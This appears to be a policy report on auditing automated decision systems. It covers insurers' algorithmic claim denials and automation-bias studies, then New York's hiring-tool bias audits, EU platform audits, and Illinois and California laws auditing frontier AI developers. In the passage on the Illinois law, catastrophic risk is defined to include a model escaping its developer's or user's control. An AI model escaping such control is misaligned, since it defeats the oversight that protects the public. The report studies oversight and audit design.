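UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the tool's source code, data or rules. The code would help explain a forecast, but pay and disciplinary records are better evidence of whether employees felt free to ignore one. An ordinary decision log would not include these records, so an auditor of human oversight also needs access to personnel policies.

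UnitedHealth argued that the work of its AI Review Board, an internal audit body, was irrelevant to the case. The plaintiffs sued in November 2023 and waited more than two years for an order requiring the company to disclose the board's records. Elkins also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase alone does not show how much was due to the tool and how much to a general decision to be stricter.

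No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians' judgement. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to become a class action. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight. Some banned decisions made by a machine alone, some let officials overrule the machine's advice, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm because they make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame the official who approved its output. He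 wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

Later experiments support the first part of his argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half the doctors got sound advice on every case, while the other half got advice with deliberate errors on three. The first group scored 84.9 percent on average and the second 73.3 percent. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so a short course is unlikely to solve the problem.

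In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates of different races. Participants chose the groups at about equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90 percent of the time. Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies on reviewers in the same position to notice and override a biased ranking.

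Both experiments used artificial tasks in which mistakes harmed nobody, so professionals might be more careful with real patients or applicants. On the other hand, participants did not have thousands of cases waiting or an employer tracking their speed.

The best evidence for human review comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who answer calls about possible child abuse see a computer-generated risk score before they decide whether to investigate, and the fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later calculated what the scores should have been. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

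These employees had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they knew things the score did not reflect. This fits the findings of *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. People and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people alone were better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better.

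Like the Allegheny staff, van Terheyden's outside reviewer had information the system lacked, because the reviewer read the medical record and PxDx compared only codes. The reviewer also did not work for Cigna. Human review therefore seems worth requiring where reviewers have such information, enough time to use it and the freedom to disagree, but a second person who looks at the same score for a second or two adds very little.

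### Approving every decision or auditing a sample

Reviewers who approve each decision can prevent harm, but they see one case at a time, and the longer they spend on it, the longer other cases wait. Auditing a sample afterwards gives auditors more time for each case and lets them compare it with others, but by then the decisions have already taken effect.

The choice between reviewing decisions beforehand and auditing them afterward should depend partly on whether a mistake can be corrected. Cigna could repay every patient whose blood test it wrongly refused to cover, so a careful audit followed by refunds would probably protect those patients better than having reviewers hastily sign 300,000 denials. A refund is a poor remedy for an elderly patient who left a nursing facility too early. Decisions about such care need a proper review beforehand, and an audit to check the quality of the reviews.

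Audits of rare errors take a lot of reading. Suppose that a fraction *p* of decisions contain an error, and a committee reads *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance that it sees at least one error is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

For this to reach 95 percent, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly 3/*p*. The table assumes ten minutes per record.

| Errors | Records to read | Hours |
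|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 499 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4,993 |

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions, the committee must read about 3,000 records. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person. Cigna's doctors apparently spent only 100 hours on all 300,000 refusals. Reading each refusal for ten minutes would have taken 50,000 hours.

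The number of records that readers must check hardly changes with the total number of decisions, so the work is a lighter burden for a large insurer than for a small one. But the calculation assumes that readers recognise every error they see. If they miss half, they need to read about 6,000 records. Finding one error shows only that errors happen, and estimating how common they are requires reading more records.

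Smaller samples are good enough for common problems. If the 300 class members in the UnitedHealth order were chosen at random, the sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case of a problem that affected one patient in 100, but only a 26 percent chance for a problem that affected one in 1,000.

Auditors can save time by looking where errors are likely, for example at refusals signed within seconds or at types of claim that patients often win on appeal. Suppose that 300,000 refusals include 300 errors, and that a filter selects 3,000 refusals containing 150 of the errors. One in 20 of the selected refusals is then wrong, so an auditor who reads 59 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This takes about ten hours, compared with about 500 hours for the same chance with a random sample of all the refusals.

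The committee cannot estimate the overall error rate from a targeted sample, and the sample leaves out errors in records the filter doesn't select. Appeals are an especially skewed sample because they over-represent people who are persistent or, like van Terheyden, medically trained. A company that knows how the filter works can also avoid it, for instance by having its doctors wait a minute before signing. The committee should therefore also read some records chosen at random.

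### AI tools that choose what people read

Software can do some of this sifting, and lawyers have used it for years. In the Cigna case, both sides agreed on a protocol for "technology-assisted review", in which software learns from lawyers' choices which documents are relevant. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) reported that software-assisted teams found 77 percent of the relevant documents on average, compared with 59 percent for people who read everything. The software-assisted teams had to read only about 2 percent of the collection themselves.

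Sweden's MASAI trial offers stronger evidence from medicine. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI first scored the scans for risk. In the AI group, two radiologists read the scans scored as riskiest and one read the rest, and radiologists still made the decisions. Screening in this group found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. Results published in 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 in the ordinary screening group.

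The researchers could find out which scans the AI had wrongly ranked as safe because cancer eventually becomes apparent, but a wrongful insurance denial may never come to light if nobody appeals it.

AI agents' logs are harder to analyze. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating AI agents, and people marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so today's tools should do much better, but a regulator would need a new test of this kind to know how much better.

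A committee that trusts its sifting tool can also start accepting the tool's output without checking it, which is the habit it is supposed to detect in others. It should regularly read some of the records the tool has passed as harmless, and plant known errors to see whether the tool and the readers find them. Airports test their security staff this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The committee should also choose its own AI tool, because one from the company under audit, or one built on the same model as the system it checks, may miss the same errors as that system.

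### Laws that require a human decision

Before anyone sued Cigna, California's Health and Safety Code already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd applied that rule to PxDx and held that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a violation.

SB 1120, in force since January 2025, expressly extends the rule to AI. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Insurers must also let the state inspect their tools and must periodically review the tools' performance.

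The law specifies who must decide and what that person must consider, but it sets no minimum review time and does not require a log of what the reviewer opened. An insurer could have a doctor merely sign each refusal and claim to comply, and an inspector without such a log would struggle to prove otherwise. Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, goes a little further in its wording. It requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, but independent judgement is just as hard to verify afterwards.

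State laws also have limited reach because federal law displaces many state rules for employers' health plans and for Medicare Advantage. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case therefore had to rely on the company's own promise, in its plan documents, that physicians would make coverage decisions. Without that promise, they would have had far fewer grounds to sue.

California has tried to apply the same principle to dismissals. SB 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have had to review its output and gather other relevant information, such as supervisors' evaluations and the worker's personnel file. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that its restrictions were too broad. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced another bill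 on the subject, SB 947, in 2026. Whether or not that bill has been signed, the duty to gather other information is worth copying, because it gives the reviewer facts that the system may lack and leaves documents that an auditor can check.

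## Mandatory algorithm audits so far: hiring tools in New York and large platforms in Europe

Laws that require a human decision mostly leave insurers and employers to check their own compliance. But New York City and the European Union require yearly outside audits of some algorithms, with public results. New York's law requires one fairly simple calculation for hiring tools, while auditors in Europe must assess the largest online platforms against dozens of duties.

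### What New York's law requires

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls the law the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and the employer has notified candidates or employees. The auditor must be independent, a requirement with the same purpose as the rules Congress wrote after Enron. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but note that the law doesn't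 specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant.

New York City's law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, so an employer is covered only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's ranking of applicants 40 percent of the weight and the interview 30 percent needs an audit, but one that uses the same tool and gives each 35 percent does not.

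### Working out an impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

```
impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group
```

Suppose 360 men and 240 women apply to a shop in Queens, and its hiring tool selects 90 of the men and 42 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 25 percent for men and 17.5 percent for women, which gives the women an impact ratio of 17.5 / 25 = 0.70. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination and deserves investigation. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the shop can publish 0.70 and keep using the tool.

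The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, because selection rates for very small groups are unreliable. In a group of five people, a single decision changes the rate by 20 percentage points. But Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted a fifth of all ratios under this rule, mostly those for indigenous groups.

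For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 300 men and 300 women apply, and 156 men and 144 women score above the median. The rates are 52 and 48 percent, so the published ratio is 0.92. If the recruiter reads only the top 40 applications, and 28 are from men and 12 from women, the ratio for applications read is 0.43.

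The audit also doesn't test how well the tool finds suitable workers. A tool that picked applicants at random would get ratios close to 1. The required calculation doesn't cover age or disability. The audit also may not help a woman whom a tool marked down for a gap in her employment, because the tool might favour women on other grounds and leave the overall ratio looking fair.

The rules also leave much of the audit method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors must decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for an audit firm and built software to run these audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they list the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered among the problems they met.

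### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In late 2023 Wright and colleagues trained 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending at most 30 minutes on each. Eighteen employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audit reports and 12 had posted notices.

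The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice emailed after an application. The search also took place only about four months after enforcement began, but a later count was low too. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits published by early November 2024, and found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

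An employer with no audit on its website might not use a hiring tool, might give the tool's output too little weight to be covered, or might have an audit and be hiding it. The missing audits therefore don't establish that nearly every employer was breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law, "null compliance". When the team contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

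Published audits probably show better results than unpublished ones, because employers with bad results have a strong reason not to publish. A published ratio of 0.70 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and losing that case might cost far more than a fine for not publishing. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, people who work for audit firms said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

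### The state comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper (2026). DCWP waited for complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received two in that period. Few complaints are to be expected, since applicants often can't tell that a tool has screened them. Complaining was also difficult, as nine of the 12 test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached DCWP.

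DCWP had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. Although these were only potential violations, the difference suggests that DCWP's checks were superficial. According to the comptroller's statement, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, which is when an enforcement agency is most needed.

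DCWP agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The agency has since gained more money and staff, a new research division, and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

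The city council has moved more cautiously. *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, and a bill introduced in May would create an office to handle complaints about AI. Neither measure changes which employers need an audit. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, which could reveal how much weight an employer gives a tool's ranking. But Wright and colleagues read Local Law 144 as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own, so it is unclear how much subpoenas would help in hiring cases.

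The city would probably achieve more with a simple amendment requiring every large employer to state in a short signed filing whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, how much weight it gives the output. A missing or false filing would then be a clear violation.

### What Europe requires of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those duties include assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights, public health and civic debate. Under Article 37, each provider must pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year.

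An auditor of a large platform in Europe has much more access than a hiring auditor in New York. The platform must open its premises to the auditor, provide all relevant data, including data about its algorithms, and answer questions. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must not do so for 12 months afterwards. A firm may audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row, and its fee must not depend on the result.

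The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must recommend specific improvements unless the opinion is "positive". The platform then has one month to report how it will carry out the recommendations. It may reject a recommendation, but must give reasons and describe any alternative measures. Both reports become public, with confidential material removed.

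Zornetta (2026) considers the audits one of the DSA's most significant innovations, because outsiders previously had no way to verify what platforms disclosed about themselves. If an audit opinion is negative, the European Commission, which enforces these duties, must still make its own findings before it can impose a fine.

### What the first two rounds found

Nineteen services published audits in late 2024. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The second round, a year later, produced 23 reports.

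KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 84 percent of overall opinions as negative in the first round and 83 percent in the second. Because failing a single duty is generally enough for a negative overall opinion, these figures hardly distinguish a platform that sends some notices late from one with serious failings.

The opinions on individual duties are more informative. Between the two rounds, the share of positive opinions rose from 72 to 79 percent and the share of negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 percent. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, describes this as steady improvement. However, the percentages exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, including some of the most contentious.

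Auditors were toughest on duties that are easy to check. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43 percent of opinions on this duty were negative, up from 15 percent. Auditors gave no negative opinions on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see.

### How deep the audits went

That clean result means less than it seems to because the auditors examined little of how these algorithms behave, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), which reviewed most of the first-round reports. In its report on YouTube, EY stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It did check that the main parameters in the code matched YouTube's public description. That check is useful, but it doesn't show whether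 the system promotes harmful videos.

Holznagel's main complaint is that EY's criteria for auditing Facebook mostly copied the text of the law and added definitions of vague words from Meta, Facebook's owner. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. For example, Facebook had to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling its users. Campaigners objected that the setting did not persist, but EY did not raise this as a problem. If a company defines the standard, an auditor can confirm only that the company followed its own interpretation of the law.

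The auditors' approach is partly defensible because the Commission's detailed audit rules are ambiguous and require auditors to draw on the platform's own benchmarks when they set criteria. Holznagel argues that the law requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA itself, so they have to interpret it. He sees some value in publishing the benchmarks. They showed, for instance, that Facebook took a "timely" answer to a complaint to mean one within 72 hours, and a regulator or court can now decide whether that is fast enough.

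Auditors also gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the central ones on systemic risk. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised this approach, arguing that the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditors had not seen. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them. The practice left the public without an independent opinion on the issues that worried the regulator most. Albert reports that the Commission had not formally responded to it by December 2025, although the Commission's rules call for a clear opinion on compliance, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*.

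### X replaces its auditor

X, formerly Twitter, hired the consulting firm FTI for its first audit. The Commission was already investigating X's handling of systemic risks, but FTI still gave an opinion on X's systemic-risk duties, and was the only first-round auditor to give a negative one. Albert describes basic gaps in X's risk assessments, including one assessment that X claimed to have done but did not produce.

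X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission might eventually interpret the law differently. For the second round, it hired another firm, BDO, which belonged to the industry group and withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. According to KPMG, all of BDO's opinions on individual duties were positive or positive with comments, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of open investigations. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

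X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and FTI's findings are still public. But other auditors now know that they may lose a client if they write a critical report. The DSA's ten-year limit doesn't prevent this, because it only caps how long a platform can keep the same auditor, and X replaced FTI after one audit.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, including those on its public archive of advertisements. It was still investigating whether X had met its systemic risk duties. It is not publicly known whether FTI's report influenced either case.

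### Comparing the two designs

| Question | Local Law 144 | DSA, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| What must the record contain? | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Evidence and opinions on a wide range of duties |
| Who writes it? | The auditor, from data that the employer or the tool's vendor supplies | The auditor, from the platform's data and documents and some tests |
| Who may read it? | The public | The Commission, and the public in edited form |
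| Who appoints and pays the auditor? | The employer | The platform |
| What follows from a bad finding? | Nothing under this law, though it may help someone sue | The platform must respond within a month, and the Commission may investigate |

New York's test is clearer than Europe's, and the city could recheck a random sample of audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The weakness is that each employer decides privately whether it needs an audit.

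The EU publishes a list of the services it has designated, so outsiders can largely tell which ones must be audited. KPMG could therefore report that Temu, a shopping site, and XNXX, a pornography site, had published no audit by December 2025. Outsiders could have learned almost nothing from a missing audit in New York, because a city can't list every employer that uses a hiring tool. A state or national law could instead require audits from the vendors, which are far fewer. It could set a threshold that outsiders can check, as the 2026 state laws do for AI developers.

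The DSA's criteria are harder to fix. The Commission could make some duties measurable, for example by setting a deadline for answering complaints and having auditors check a random sample of complaints. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a platform has done enough to protect civic debate. For that duty, it would be more honest for auditors to report the evidence they found and leave the verdict to the Commission.

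Neither law protects an auditor who reports unfavorable findings. The Commission could appoint auditors itself, as its AI Office already can under the amended AI Act, or at least require platforms to get Commission approval before dismissing one.

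## Audit laws for developers of the most capable models: Illinois and California

New York's audit law for hiring tools is hard to enforce partly because outsiders can't tell which employers it covers. Illinois has mostly avoided that problem by regulating a few very large companies. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. California followed in September with two laws that regulate AI auditors. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois or California laws, so one can judge them only by their wording.

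### Which companies Illinois covers

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Probably no more than about a dozen companies meet both tests.

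Both tests leave gaps. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a very capable model without needing an audit, and so could a company that reached the same capability with less computation. But the tests make the law easier to enforce. From January 2027 each large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Anyone will be able to compare that list with the audits on the companies' websites. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

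The law covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A model that wrongly refused loans to thousands of people would not meet this definition.

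### What the auditor has to check

Law firms describe the scope of the audit in three ways. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that it covers the developer's compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits it to the section on frontier AI frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to safety audits of the models.

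The statute supports DLA Piper's reading. Section 10(d) requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section". Section 10 deals with frameworks, but it also covers the reports that developers must publish when they release a model, the summaries of internal risks that they must send to the state, and a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, the disclosure statements and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections.

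Section 17 lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal law, and it describes the audits under such a law as covering incident reporting. That description seems too indirect to extend the audit duty in section 10(d) to incident reporting. The auditor will still see some of this material, because the framework has to explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must publish the framework and follow it. The Act does not specify how strict the safeguards must be, so the auditor mainly checks whether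 the developer has followed its framework. The auditor does not have to test a model.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that, before each new model is released, outside experts will test whether it could help someone make biological weapons. The auditor finds that the company released a model on 3 June, a week before the experts finished. The audit report must describe and explain this deviation, and the state could seek a penalty. But the developer could then change its promise to "before release, where practicable". It would have to publish the new wording and a justification within 30 days, and the next auditor would check the developer against the weaker promise. The main deterrent would be bad publicity. European auditors faced a similar problem when Meta supplied its own definitions of what the law required of Facebook.

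The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to implement the framework and given them real power. This assessment may be the most useful part of the report. In the example, the auditor could ask who approved the release on 3 June, whether that person knew the tests were unfinished, and whether anyone with the authority to delay the release had objected.

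The answers depend on records that the Act does not require. A developer must keep the audit report and the unredacted versions of documents it publishes, but it does not have to log the test results, warnings and approvals behind a decision to release a model. The auditor has a right to see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but that right is of little use if the company made the decision in a meeting without taking notes.

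### Choosing the auditor and controlling access

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's results.

These rules cover less than those for auditing company accounts. The Act does not explicitly ban auditors from selling consulting to the developers they audit, and it's unclear whether consulting fees count as a "financial interest". If they don't, a firm could help a developer write its framework and then audit it, much as Andersen's auditors checked deals on which their colleagues had advised Enron. A developer can also keep the same auditor indefinitely, or replace one who writes a critical report, as X did in Europe.

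The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI safety has no settled auditing standards, so each auditor will have to decide what the phrase means, probably in negotiation with the client.

Developers may require auditors to work on the company's premises, and may restrict them from taking notes or copying, keeping or removing material. These restrictions make sense because a leaked description of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But an auditor who can't keep evidence will struggle to defend a disputed finding later, and nobody else can recheck the work. Unlike the rules for company accounts, the Illinois law does not require auditors to keep working papers and creates no inspector to check them.

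### Who reads the report and what follows

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

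DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the unredacted report. Under the law's text, even when officials ask for the report, the developer need only provide it "with redactions". Another section exempts unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps because developers volunteered them or through a lawsuit. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so a court could order the developer to produce it.

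The developer therefore decides, at least at first, what its regulator may read. An official who suspects a redaction hides a violation would have to challenge it without seeing the redacted text.

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law covers. Violations include failing to have the audit done, failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about compliance, and breaking the developer's own framework. A critical audit is therefore not itself a violation, but it may describe one.

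Developers do not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations or even reply to them. Large platforms in Europe, by contrast, must respond within a month. The whistleblower protections may partly make up for this. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents can report a violation to the attorney general, and the company is not allowed to retaliate. These employees would know if a redaction or omission had made the published report misleading.

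### California regulates the auditors

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. Neither law requires anyone to have an audit, although a CBS News headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests otherwise. SB 813 expressly states that its provisions do not require one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 sets rules for people who conduct audits.

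Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. Applicants must disclose their qualifications and methods. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess, though these companies may pay them at market rates. It must also set procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report.

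Under an early version of SB 813, if someone sued over harm from a certified AI model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Lawmakers dropped this presumption. Under the final law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. The change seems wise, because the presumption would have given developers a strong motive to look for a lenient certifier.

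AB 1405 will probably affect auditors' daily work more. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

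Registered auditors will have to follow rules that Illinois lacks:

- They may not audit systems or procedures that they helped to design or run.
- Staff may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit.
- Nobody may audit work for which they had material responsibility as the company's employee in the previous 12 months.
- The report must disclose anything the auditor could not assess and any serious gaps in evidence or access.
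- The auditor must keep the evidence behind its results for at least ten years.

Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The law also protects auditors' employees who report violations.

Registration does not prove competence. An auditor submits its certifications, its procedures and a self-description of up to 500 words, and the agency must publish a statement that it does not endorse anyone on the list. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards. This should bring experienced firms into the market quickly, but PCAOB inspections show that accountants don't always meet those standards even in financial audits. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cited an estimate that running the registry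 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill.

It is unclear whether someone who audits a San Francisco developer for compliance with Illinois law would have to register. "State law" most likely means California's law, but California already requires large developers to publish and follow similar frameworks, so an auditor might well check compliance with both states' laws at once. If so, the developer would have to let the auditor keep evidence that Illinois law would allow the developer to withhold.

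Illinois audits begin on the day California's criteria for IVOs are due and a year before the registry deadline, so developers will have to choose their first auditors without the criteria or the registry to guide them.

### Supporters and opponents

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the California bill.

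Anthropic wants to go further than Illinois. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared advanced AI models to aircraft and argued that testing by qualified outsiders should be mandatory and that the authorities should block the release of unsafe models. The company's accompanying proposal would give evaluators access to its most capable models and let them publish their disagreements with its risk reports. Anthropic also suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer.

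Companies' support for a law is weak evidence that it will constrain them. SB 315 mostly requires developers to keep promises they write themselves. Complying may also cost less for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already admit outside assessors voluntarily, than for rivals that don't. Still, the companies' support makes it harder to argue that audits are impractical.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objects that separate state laws fragment regulation. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days, and New York's definition of a catastrophe starts at 100 deaths or serious injuries instead of 50. But the three laws are otherwise so similar that DLA Piper sees an emerging national standard. The objection is weakest on audits, because only Illinois requires them of these developers. It would become stronger if other states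 also required audits. Section 17 of the Illinois law lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law, but not through another state's.

The more serious complaint is that hardly anyone is qualified to do these audits. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) is less dismissive but calls the field fragmented and its work largely ad hoc.

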